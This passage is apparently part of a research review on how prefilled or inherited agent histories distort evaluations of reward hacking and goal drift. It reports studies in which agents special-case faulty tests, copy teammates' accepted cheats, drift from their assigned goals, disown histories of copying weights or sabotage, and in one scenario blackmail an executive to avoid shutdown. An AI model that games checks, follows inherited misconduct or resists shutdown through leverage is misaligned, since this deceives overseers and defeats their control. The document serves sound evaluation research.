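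By contrast, Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to pursue the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. They also suggest that the models may have treated each turn afresh partly because the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Consistent with the second explanation, the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing older turns from the context reduced self-conditioning in a model that doesn't reason.

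Ordinary step-by-step reasoning, with the earlier steps left in the context, did not protect Gemma 3 models. This result fits both explanations, so it is unclear whether a reasoning agent that keeps its earlier reasoning would be protected. In a late-state test, losing the old reasoning when rebuilding a state could therefore weaken the influence of the failures.

Editing histories that contain reasoning is also difficult. If an evaluator changes an answer but leaves the correct reasoning above it, the experiment partly tests how the model handles the contradiction. The same could happen with the astropy agent if the evaluator edits only the test report to turn a successful step into a failure, because the agent's later comments would still describe a success.

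These experiments differ from a coding task in two further ways. The model gets no feedback when its totals are wrong, whereas the astropy agent sees every rejection. The experiments also have no environment, and *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that without one, the effect of the record can't be separated from the effect of the state of the world. A failed astropy fix leaves both a record in the context and altered code in the repository. If an evaluator deletes only the record, the agent is left with a damaged repository and no explanation.

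Self-conditioning might make an agent that has failed honestly less likely to cheat. If a model tends to repeat what its history shows it doing, ten honest but unsuccessful fixes should encourage an eleventh honest fix, but the pressure from those failures would push the agent towards cheating. If both effects occur, a gaming rate measured after ten failures combines them, and their balance could shift with how much of the history the agent sees.

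### Four ways to give the astropy agent ten failures

Suppose an evaluator wants to start the astropy agent after ten failures. The evaluator can supply the failures in four ways. In every version, the agent sees the same instructions and tools, and the evaluator raises the usual limit of ten submissions to twenty, which leaves the agent ten more.

| Prefix | What it holds constant | What differs from a real run of ten failures |
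|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating ten failures | The files, the visible error report and all the text except the number | The context and files contain no trace of the earlier attempts |
| Ten invented failures | The length and style of the history, compared with an invented history without failures | A person chose the attempts, and they may be too tidy |
| Ten failures by another model | The attempts, error reports and files, for every model that the evaluator tests | The author, the style and the skill behind the attempts |
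| The model's own ten failures | The author, the style and the link between the attempts, comments and files | Nothing, if the evaluator restores the state fully, but each run has a different history |

A sentence stating the number of failed attempts gives the cleanest comparison between one failure and ten, because only the number changes. But an agent that checks the repository will find no sign of ten attempts, and it may decide that the sentence is false or that someone has reset the files. A rise in gaming would show that the stated number matters, but if gaming doesn't rise, the agent might still respond to failures it can see.

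An evaluator who invents the failures can copy Sinha and colleagues' design and write two histories of equal length, one with ten failed fixes and one with ten successful pieces of work. The difference in gaming between the two then measures the effect of the failures separately from the effect of length. The evaluator should apply each invented fix and run the tests, so that the error reports are real and match the code. Even then, a person might write ten different, sensible fixes where a real agent would try the same one four times and complain about it.

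Another model's failures have this natural messiness, and an evaluator can use them to compare several models from the same starting point. But the tested model might never have made those attempts. If it notices the contradictory test at once, its own runs would rarely reach a state where it has missed the problem ten times. The tested model may also be less ready to accept failed work as its own than successful work. If the evaluator labels the failures as a teammate's, the agent has no failures of its own to respond to.

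The model's own failures best match a real late state, but they can take many runs to collect. Qwen cheated in 97% of its astropy episodes under the ten-submission limit, so at most about 3% could have ended with ten honest submissions rejected. The evaluator would need at least 33 full runs on average to get each such prefix, and the model may have been unusually honest in those runs. Comparing the tenth rejection with the first in the same run also changes the number of failures, the code and the context length at once.

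Another comparison would test whether the build-up of failures matters. The evaluator takes a prefix with ten of the model's own failures and makes a second version, which keeps the files and the tenth attempt but replaces the first nine attempts with a sentence saying that they failed. The evaluator can keep the lengths equal by adding unrelated material, such as pages of the library's documentation, before that sentence. On an open-weight model, the evaluator can also check that task badness is similar at the end of both versions. If it is, and the agent still games the task less often from the shortened history, then the full record of failures has an effect that the level of task badness does not capture.

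## Experiments with inserted hacks and drifted histories

An evaluator can insert hacks as well as failures into the agent's history. If gaming then rises, there are three possible reasons. The hack may show the agent how to pass the check. It may suggest that hacking is permitted, for example because the check accepted it and nobody objected. Or the agent may keep hacking because models tend to continue the behavior in their history. A prefix can supply some of these influences without the others, so an inserted hack may not have the same effect as one the agent devised and carried out itself.

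### One accepted cheat

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong value. The instructions forbade special-casing test inputs and told the agent to write ABORT and explain why if it could not complete the task. In the team conditions, the agent could also open a record of its teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each submission.

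A single accepted cheat in the record had a large effect, and further cheats added little:

| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it probably didn't refrain from cheating just because it couldn't copy the code.

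Agents copied a hack that another agent had written in 48 of 84 cases, but one that the experimenters had written in only 11 of 84. An evaluator who writes a hack by hand may therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a real one. Cheating also depended on the programming problem. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated.

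These results come from a preprint, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Most of the detailed comparisons, including all those in the next table, use only Luna.

### Method, permission or course

| Comparison | Cheating | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Working cheat shown without a source, against no cheat | 20% against 7% | Method |
| Told that passing code is accepted, against not told (no cheat in view) | 44% against 6% | Permission |
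| Acceptance stands, against acceptance later reversed | 96% against 68% | Permission |
| Cheat shown as the agent's own, against a teammate's | 86% against 100% | Course |
| New problem after seeing an accepted cheat, against after an empty record | 70% against 32% | All three |

The clearest evidence that permission encourages cheating comes from agents who saw no cheat. Agents given one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents without it. The sentence doesn't describe how to cheat, and these agents had no earlier cheat to continue. The conditions weren't identical, since the first group worked alone and the second worked in teams with an empty record. The same sentence probably explains why Luna cheated so often with no cheat in the record.

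Vaid also showed agents the same cheat with different labels. Agents copied it far more often when the record marked it as accepted than when it was rejected, reversed or unlabelled. Agents may avoid a cheat labelled "rejected" because they infer that the code doesn't work. The reversed acceptance is a better test of whether permission matters, because the record still shows that the code passed. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when one line was added to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Some of that drop may come from the threat of a penalty rather than the loss of permission.

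Even so, 68% is a high rate for a cheat that the record shows someone was punished for. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. The agents probably didn't think cheating was allowed. They may have cheated because the record gave them code that passes the faulty test, which every correct solution fails.

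Showing agents a cheat as a snippet with no source tested the effect of the method directly, and it raised cheating only from 4 to 12 of 60. Saying that the snippet came from a teammate whose work the system had accepted made no difference, which seems to contradict the large effect of the labels. This may be because the experiment was the first, run before any team had produced a cheat to show. The experimenters had therefore probably written the snippets themselves, and a contrived cheat may have little effect whatever its label.

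There is less evidence that one hack leads an agent to keep hacking. If agents tended to stay consistent with their own past behavior, they should copy a cheat more readily when it is presented as their own earlier attempt rather than a teammate's. The opposite happened. Of 84 agents, 72 copied their "own" cheat and all 84 copied a teammate's. But the agents hadn't actually made the earlier attempt, and they may have treated a cheat described as theirs differently from one they had just committed. The result is therefore only weak evidence about whether an agent would continue its own hack.

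The carry-over to a new problem looks more like a course, because the new record was empty. Most of the agents that saw the accepted cheat had probably also cheated on the first problem, so the conversation contained their own hack as well as the teammate's code and the acceptance label. Most of the effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Notes could have included the method and the permission in a sentence each, so the drop suggests that the agent's own earlier turns matter, but the notes may also have left out the cheat.

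Agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail, even when the record showed no cheating. When the record showed six teammates failing, 14% of agents cheated, compared with 0% when the record was empty. If a prefix contains both a hack and the failures that led to it, an evaluator needs a control with the same failures but no hack.

An evaluator could separate the three explanations for the astropy agent by changing what the inserted hack provides. Suppose the agent has already rewritten the expected text in an easier test. The evaluator can remove the method by making the remaining test file read-only, so that the agent would need a different cheat. The evaluator can remove the permission by adding a message that a reviewer has restored the easier test and does not accept such changes. The evaluator can remove the course of action by having a teammate make the edit instead of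 the agent. If gaming stays high after the first two changes and falls after the third, the agent is probably continuing its own course of action.

### Which hack the prefix contains

Agents may copy one hack readily and ignore another, even when both work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models until they cheated on programming tests. The researchers then gave other models several of the resulting submissions as reference code for new tasks. Some submissions included a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass, while others exited with a success code before the test could fail.

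With five submissions as references, Claude Opus 4.7 used a confirmed hack in 74% of its own submissions when the source model mainly used the configuration file, and in 15% when the source model mainly used the early exit. Hu and colleagues suggest that the file looks like reusable test infrastructure, whereas the exit has no obvious connection to the task. The measured effect of a prior hack could therefore vary about fivefold depending on which hack the evaluator chooses. The two hacks came from different source models, so other differences in the submitted code may also have contributed.

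A model that rarely copies hacks isn't necessarily well aligned. Several weaker models almost never copied either hack, perhaps because they couldn't recognise or reproduce it. GPT-5.5 is a strong coder and also stayed near zero on its first attempt. But when that attempt failed and it could revise its code using the error report, it hacked in up to 25% of the episodes with references from the configuration-file source. These episodes covered only tasks that GPT-5.5 had already failed once, so they were probably harder than average. An evaluator who scored only the first submission after an inserted hack would have missed nearly all of this cheating.

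The comments around a hack may also matter. Hu and colleagues passed the early exit along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, each of which used the previous agent's code as a reference. On hard tasks, the agents increasingly justified the exit in comments, and the justifications became more persuasive. The team then gave the sixth agent's code to Qwen3-235B as a reference. After a failed first attempt, Qwen3-235B hacked in 83% of episodes with this code, compared with 16% with code from the original source. A plausible excuse could make the hack seem permitted, though the later code may also have differed in other ways. An evaluator who strips the comments from a recorded hack to tidy the prefix may therefore see a smaller effect.

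Whether a hack persists along such a chain also depends on how often honest work succeeds. Hu and colleagues derive a factor by which the share of hacks among passing submissions changes at each handover, while hacks are still rare:

R = k × θ₁ / u₀

Here k is the number of reference submissions, θ₁ is the chance that an agent hacks when exactly one of them contains a hack, and u₀ is the agent's success rate when none does. In an invented example with five references and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 if honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the hack dies out. If they succeed 30% of the time, R is 1.67 and the hack spreads, although the agents are no more willing to copy it. A branched test that measures only the next attempt would give the same result in both cases.

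### Traders who continue each other's runs

Experiments on *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions, test more directly what happens when a model inherits a history. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the portfolio companies' emissions. Stocks with high growth also had high emissions, so the agent couldn't pursue both profit and low emissions.

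In one version, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Its history was therefore full of profitable, high-emission purchases that had been correct when it made them. All four models had more trouble returning to the original goal after a longer profit phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best: in 240 runs on its own history, its purchases after the switch never drifted, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks it had bought earlier.

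Arike and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini continue each other's profit phases, with messages that urged them to keep pursuing profit. Claude drifted in its purchases too, which it had not done after its own history. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's history than after its own. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini when both continued the same history. Another model's history can evidently increase or decrease drift, but here it mattered less than which model was acting.

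Arike and colleagues ran two further tests to find out why a long history has this effect. In the first, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions doesn't explain the drift. In the second, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier turns. Arike and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. An agent that only produces random strings can't trade and gets the maximum drift score, so the test may be measuring a loss of competence instead of a change of goal.

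### Taking over after thirty steps

Later models mostly hold their goal in the same simulation, at least on their own histories. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit for 30 steps while news stories and messages from stakeholders urged them to care about emissions. The drift score ranges from 0 to 1 and, when all the money is in stocks, equals the share invested in the wrong ones. Over ten runs per model, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while every other model stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

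The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the other models continue it for ten steps under the same pressure. Several of them now drifted too. The table also includes results from a second test, in which models continued their own histories after the goal had changed.

| Model | After GPT-4o-mini's 30 steps | After its own 15 steps, with the goal reversed |
|---|---|---|
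| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | Keeps to the old goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually sees the right goal but struggles to carry it out | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No consistent recovery | Keeps to the old goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually sees the right goal but struggles to carry it out | Mostly adopts the new goal |
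| GPT-5-mini | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5.1 | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |

GPT-5.1 was the only model to resist inherited drift in every version of the trading task. In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps cutting emissions as a temporary goal. It then ran for ten more steps, when it should have pursued profit, before another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a score of zero within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into the right stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones.

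The drift score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of behaviour, which correspond to new gaming and failure to repair an old hack in the terms used earlier. An agent that takes over a portfolio full of the wrong stocks starts with a high score and keeps it until it sells them, even if every purchase it makes is correct. Recovery also depends on the wording of the instructions. Menon and colleagues had included a line telling the agent to reinvest its existing holdings as well as its new budget. Without that line, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from uncertainty about whether to undo a predecessor's decisions.

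The inherited history may also have made the drift seem permitted, because an agent that drifts in the simulation begins to receive messages praising its new direction. A model that took over from GPT-4o-mini therefore saw both the wrong investments and apparent approval of them. In one run, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation and "positive recognition" while continuing to buy green stocks. To separate the effect of the investments from that of the praise, the researchers would need to delete the praise from one copy of the history.

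Simple tests of obedience didn't predict which models would drift. When a user message directly contradicted the goal in the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 models. Yet it was among the models that drifted further after the takeover.

### When the history is the model's own

This kind of inertia can also occur when a model continues its own history. In the goal-reversal test, each model spent 15 steps maximising profit. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions and let the same model continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Claude usually noticed the conflict. In one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!", and decided to sell everything.

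Of these trading tests, only this one has models continue their own history when that history conflicts with their current instructions from the first step. The models compare differently here than in the takeover test. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning followed GPT-4o-mini's drift in the takeover but switched goals reliably after its own profitable trades. This doesn't show that Gemini is more influenced by another model's text than by its own, because the two histories also differ in length, in the goal the model has to return to and in the messages it has received.

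The test is also unusual in that the model's earlier trades were right when it made them and the instructions then changed without announcement, whereas an agent that has drifted has broken instructions that were there all along. A closer match for gaming would be to take a run in which the agent itself hacked under the original rules and restart it just after the hack.

### Why an inherited history can overstate drift

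Menon and colleagues provide the closest available comparison between full and prefilled runs for drift within an episode. Both kinds of run use the same models, task, goal and kind of pressure, and they differ mainly in whether the model produced the first 30 steps itself. A test that used only the prefilled history would have suggested that Gemini 2.5 Flash is prone to drift late in an episode, but the model showed almost no drift in its full runs.

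The earlier split between state weights and behaviour within a state explains how both results can be true. The prefilled test starts every continuation in a drifted state, while the model's own runs almost never reached one. Even if the model always kept drifting from that state, the state would contribute little to the overall rate because its weight is close to zero. The weight may not be exactly zero, since with ten out of ten runs clean, the true share of runs that drift could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

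The prefilled test could also be wrong about what the model does once it has drifted. Checking this would require branching from runs in which Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted by itself, and there were none. The contrast therefore shows that a foreign history can greatly overstate how often a model drifts spontaneously, but it doesn't separate the effect of the foreign text from the effect of starting in a bad state.

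The experiments also have two smaller gaps. The full runs ended at step 30, but the inherited runs were scored on steps 31 to 40, so there is no matching data for models continuing their own histories. Every takeover in the main test continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and another drifted history might have had a different effect.

The result was different in a simulated emergency room, where the instructions told the agent to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while warnings and reports of deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, every model except Qwen3-235B largely recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning had drifted somewhat in their own full runs, so a test based on the inherited history might have *understated* drift for these two. Each model had only five runs.

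Menon and colleagues think transfer was weaker mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A badly sorted queue is probably also easier to repair. An agent can reorder the whole queue in one response, and badly placed patients leave it as doctors see them, whereas the wrong stocks stay in the portfolio until the agent sells them. If this is right, an inherited hack should have a longer-lasting effect when it leaves behind something that takes work to undo, such as code that depends on an altered test.

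Histories written by another model can also distort comparisons between models. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models write the last reply in dialogues begun by each of the other eight, and compared the results with dialogues the same model had written throughout. On a test of following accumulated instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with all eight of the other models' histories than with its own. On questions about a passage of text, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with all eight. The largest changes on the instruction test were a loss of 8 points and a gain of 13.

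Two numbers per model accounted for about 70% of the variation: how much its text influences others, and how strongly it reacts to text that isn't its own. A model's reaction on one of the two tasks was only weakly related to its reaction on the other (correlation about 0.2), so an evaluator may not be able to measure the reaction once and use it to correct later tests. These tasks measure accuracy rather than gaming and involve a single reply, but the results are still a reason for caution when ranking several models by their gaming rates from one shared prefix bank.

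### When agents really do inherit work

Evaluators should sometimes test how a model behaves when it inherits another model's history. Codex, Claude Code and similar coding tools let users change models in the middle of a task, and users often start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when the first gets stuck. The stronger model then normally starts from a history full of another model's failed attempts, so its behaviour after taking over matters even if it would never have reached that state alone.

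In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured how such a switch affects the quality of the work. They ran agents on SWE-bench Verified and changed the model partway through. The new model received either the full history, with no message about the change, or only the edited files and a short note saying that a previous agent had worked on the task. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the weaker Haiku 4.5 with the full history, it closed only 47% of the gap in success rate between the two models. With just the files and the note, it closed 64%. For GPT-5.6 Sol taking over from Luna, the figures were 36% and 84%.

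In the opposite direction, the weaker Claude model kept 50% of the stronger model's advantage with the full history but only 28% with the files alone. Since the files were the same in both conditions, the missing history probably made the difference, although the note about a previous agent may have contributed. An evaluator could use the same design to study gaming after a switch. If the new model games the task more with the full history than with the files alone, the predecessor's words and actions have an effect beyond the state of the repository.

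Models can also pick up habits from a predecessor's history. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models between linked tasks such as buying several compatible products. On its own history, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After inheriting the smaller model's history, it did so almost as rarely as that model. Inheriting a weaker model's history also generally lowered success, even when the researchers compared only histories with the same successes and failures, so the later models weren't just reacting to how well the earlier tasks had gone.

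Choi and colleagues measure how far a model moves towards its predecessor as a share of the difference between the two. The same measure would work for gaming:

share adopted = (rate after inheriting − own rate) / (predecessor's rate − own rate)

If a model games the task in 5% of its own late states, its predecessor does so in 45%, and the model does so in 25% after taking over from its predecessor, its rate has moved half of the way towards the predecessor's. A fraction near zero would mean the model behaves as it does on its own histories. Calculating this fraction requires full runs of both models, and the result becomes unstable when their own rates are similar.

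Replacing the old history with a summary weakened the transfer of habits, much as written notes weakened the carry-over of cheating in Vaid's experiment. An evaluator therefore has to pass on the history in the same form as the product does. A test with the full history could overstate the inherited gaming in a product that passes on only a summary, and a test with a summary could miss it in a product that passes on everything.

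The prefixes should also match the deployment. For a product that moves from Haiku to Opus when Haiku gets stuck, they should be Haiku's histories from the points where users switch. These histories are off-policy for Opus but representative of what it will inherit, and the product's logs provide the state weights. Ganz and colleagues switched at fixed points in the run, whether or not the first model was struggling, so their histories probably contain fewer failures than the ones real users would hand over.

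## How models react to histories they did not write

A model that continues another model's history may drift more or less than it would on its own. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted more in the trading simulation. One possible reason for drifting less is that the model can tell that the earlier turns aren't its own. It may then treat an inserted hack as someone else's mistake and undo it, and the test will underestimate gaming. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues published measurements of this ability, which they call prefill awareness. They distinguish *detection*, in which the model answers correctly when asked whether the earlier text is its own, from *resistance*, in which it abandons the inserted course, with or without comment.

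### A test with harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a harmful history may have recognised the text as foreign, or it may object to the harm. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They had GPT-5 write 3,000 of these and kept about half after removing duplicates. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and used only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

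For each question, they inserted text that argued for the option the model doesn't choose. They did this in three ways:

- *Altered reasoning* is a passage of reasoning that breaks off in mid-sentence, and the model continues it before answering.
- An *altered opening* is the first 25 or so words of the answer, also broken off.
- An *altered past turn* is a complete earlier answer, followed by a user message that asks for one final choice.

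After the model gave its final answer, it was asked whether someone else had written any of its text. It had to reply immediately, without reasoning. A judge model assessed whether the final answer departed from the inserted position.

With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a balanced detection accuracy of 67.6%, which is the average of the share of altered texts it flagged and the share of unaltered texts it correctly claimed as its own. It had no false positives, so it must have flagged just over a third of the altered texts. It resisted in 48.6% of cases. Under the strongest prompting the researchers tried, detection rose to 95%. Four of the other seven models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost nothing.

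Of the three methods, altering a past turn is closest to a late-state test, in which the evaluator edits complete earlier turns. It is also the only one that Claude 4.6 and later models still accept. Opus 4.5 flagged only 9% of the altered turns but abandoned the inserted position in about a third of cases. It changed its answer about 1% of the time when the past turn was its own. An evaluator who checked only whether the model flagged the edits would have missed most of the influence of the model's own preferences.

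Across all models, methods and directions of argument, detection accuracy and resistance were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08). This correlation is between average rates, so the two can still be linked in individual responses. With altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted without detecting the insertion in 25% of cases and detected it without resisting in 11%. Combined with the totals, these figures imply that it resisted about two thirds of the insertions it detected, but fewer than 40% of those it didn't. With altered openings, the two rates were nearly the same.

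Even where detection and resistance are linked, detection may not cause the resistance. The follow-up question came last, so a model that had changed course could see that its answer contradicted the earlier text. Half of Opus 4.5's explanations for why it thought it had not written a past turn cited a contradiction of this kind.

### Style and preference

In the Claude models, detection depended mostly on style. Having other models reword the inserted text while keeping its argument multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5 and by 22.7 for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The rewording made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash, which was more sensitive to which option the text supported.

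Resistance depended on the model's preferences, and rewording had little consistent effect on it. The odds of resisting were between 6.5 and 32 times as high when the text argued against the model's usual choice as when it argued for it. Some of this difference comes from the measure itself, because a model has little reason to depart from text it agrees with. A better comparison uses only text that argued against the usual choice. Opus 4.5 resisted this text more often on questions where its choice had been more consistent, while its detection rate stayed about the same.

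The same pattern appeared on 331 higher-stakes questions about topics such as power-seeking, deception and everyday morality. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 87%, but its balanced detection accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. It almost never said the inserted text was not its own. It usually treated the position in that text as a trick in the question or as its own error, and in one case wrote that its first response was "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

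A hack inserted into the astropy agent's history would probably resemble these questions more than a choice between video games. If the agent restores the altered test, it may only disapprove of the edit, without recognising it as foreign. The low gaming rate would be accurate if the model also tended to undo its own hacks. But when a model hacks without prompting, something in the context has led it to do so, and an inserted hack may lack that lead-up.

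### Disowned agent histories

Wang and colleagues also tested models on 500 synthetic histories in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as copying model weights or sabotaging research. They cut each history before a late misaligned message and let the tested model write the next turn. GPT-5.2 did not continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. When they then asked who had written the earlier turns, Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the histories.

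That figure has no control, because the researchers had no histories in which Opus 4.5 had really done such things and so couldn't check whether it would disown those too. A model that denied all serious misconduct would get the same score even if it couldn't tell which histories were its own. It is also unclear how much of the models' good behaviour came from their values and how much from recognising a foreign history or a test, and their continuations rarely indicated which. Opus 4.5 criticised the earlier actions in about 48% of its continuations, while most models did so in fewer than 10%.

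A control is easy to get for ordinary coding work because the models can write the histories themselves. Six models worked on SWE-bench tasks, and each then read its own and the others' histories and judged whether it had written each one. The wording of the question made a large difference, with Opus 4.5 reaching a balanced accuracy of 80% on one wording and 52% on another, even though the second invited it to reason first. On everyday chats, Opus 4.5 did little better than chance with any wording, whereas GPT-5.2 did better on chats than on coding.

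With these coding histories, GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model also showed a *success bias*, meaning they were more likely to claim successful runs as their own than failed ones. After reading a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The astropy agent may accept the ten invented successes as its own but treat the ten invented failures as somebody else's, which could distort the comparison between them. If failures that it disowns put less pressure on it, the test will underestimate the effect of real failures. The evaluator can check for this by asking the agent whether the work was its own, both after each invented history and after failures it really produced. If the agent disowns its real failures as often as the invented ones, the inserted text isn't the cause.

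Models can also use accidental formatting as a clue that they didn't write a history. Inspect, the evaluation software in these experiments, sometimes added a tag containing a message identifier when it reloaded GPT-5.2's histories from its logs. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On SWE-bench, the rate changed by about 9 points in the other direction, but with only 47 histories per condition, that could be chance.

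Models seldom mention their suspicions unless asked. In another experiment, the researchers took 198 conversations and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at rating how suspicious a turn was, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would rate a random replaced turn as more suspicious than a random original turn about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of continuations. Searching transcripts for phrases such as "I didn't write that" will therefore miss most of what a model could detect.

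### Effects the model doesn't report

A history from another source can also affect a model that does not comment on it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments in which five instruction-tuned models each read their own and the others' answers to the same 20 prompts. The researchers measured the *entropy* of each model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

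The models' explicit verdicts about authorship relied on a different mechanism. Llama 3.1 70B answered a question and then reported whether someone else had written the start of its answer. In some runs, after the answer was complete, the researchers replaced the model's stored representation of the question with that of a related question. The answer's text stayed the same, but the verdict often flipped. Changing only the part of the representation that tracks surprise had no such effect. A model can therefore say that it wrote a passage and still continue it differently from how it would continue its own text.

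G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. They didn't test agents, whose own turns alternate with large amounts of tool output, and their models were well behind the frontier. Their results don't show whether higher entropy would make gaming more or less common. Spreading a model's probability more widely might make test edits more likely if the model almost never makes them, and less likely if it nearly always does.

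*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the question because it measured whether inserted text changes what a model decides to do. In the scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the assistant down. Four open-weight reasoning models sometimes blackmailed him. The researchers inserted single sentences into the models' reasoning to discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of the sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model's reasoning in other runs.

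All three kinds of sentence had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then sampled many continuations from the same point and picked sentences in which the model itself had expressed the intended idea. These sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. A similar scenario about exposing wrongdoing gave the same result.

Borrowing sentences from the same model's other runs worked no better than writing them by hand. The borrowed sentences were in the model's own style but came from a different context, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. Rewording an argument also hardly changed resistance. How well a passage fits the text before it may affect the model's decision more than who wrote it.

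The resampled sentences may also have been more specific than the handwritten ones. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", rejects the plan the model has just described, while a handwritten one, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could follow almost anything. The researchers matched sentences by general meaning, so some of the difference may come from what the sentences say rather than how they were produced. The pattern was also less clear on maths problems, where 32% of the resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones.

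In the blackmail scenario, the text just after a handwritten sentence showed a change of plan in 65% of cases, almost as often as after a resampled sentence (67%). But the rate of blackmail barely changed, so the models had probably returned to their original plans later. An evaluator who scored only the next step after an inserted hack could therefore report an effect that would have disappeared a few steps later.

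Deleting text can be as misleading as inserting it. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and moved its opening sentences to a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning, and those steps still affected the answer after the hint was gone. Likewise, if an evaluator deletes a hack from the astropy agent's history but leaves the agent's later comments, some of the hack's influence may remain. Comparing the two versions would then underestimate the hack's effect.

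### How a model judges its own actions

A model may also be more lenient towards a hack that it actually committed. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action in different positions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message. In the other versions, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in the same response or the next one.

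GPT-5 rated its own SWE-bench patches less accurately when they appeared in its own turn than when they appeared in a user's message. Its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when the patches were in a user's message, 0.89 when it rated a patch in the response that produced it, and 0.92 when it did so in the next turn. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches, placing them in its own turn didn't reduce its accuracy. In another setting, models were up to five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when it appeared as their own work.

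The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually produced the action, and giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce it. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, and ratings under different authorship labels typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Adding a line that says the agent wrote a hack therefore doesn't make that hack equivalent to one the agent actually wrote.

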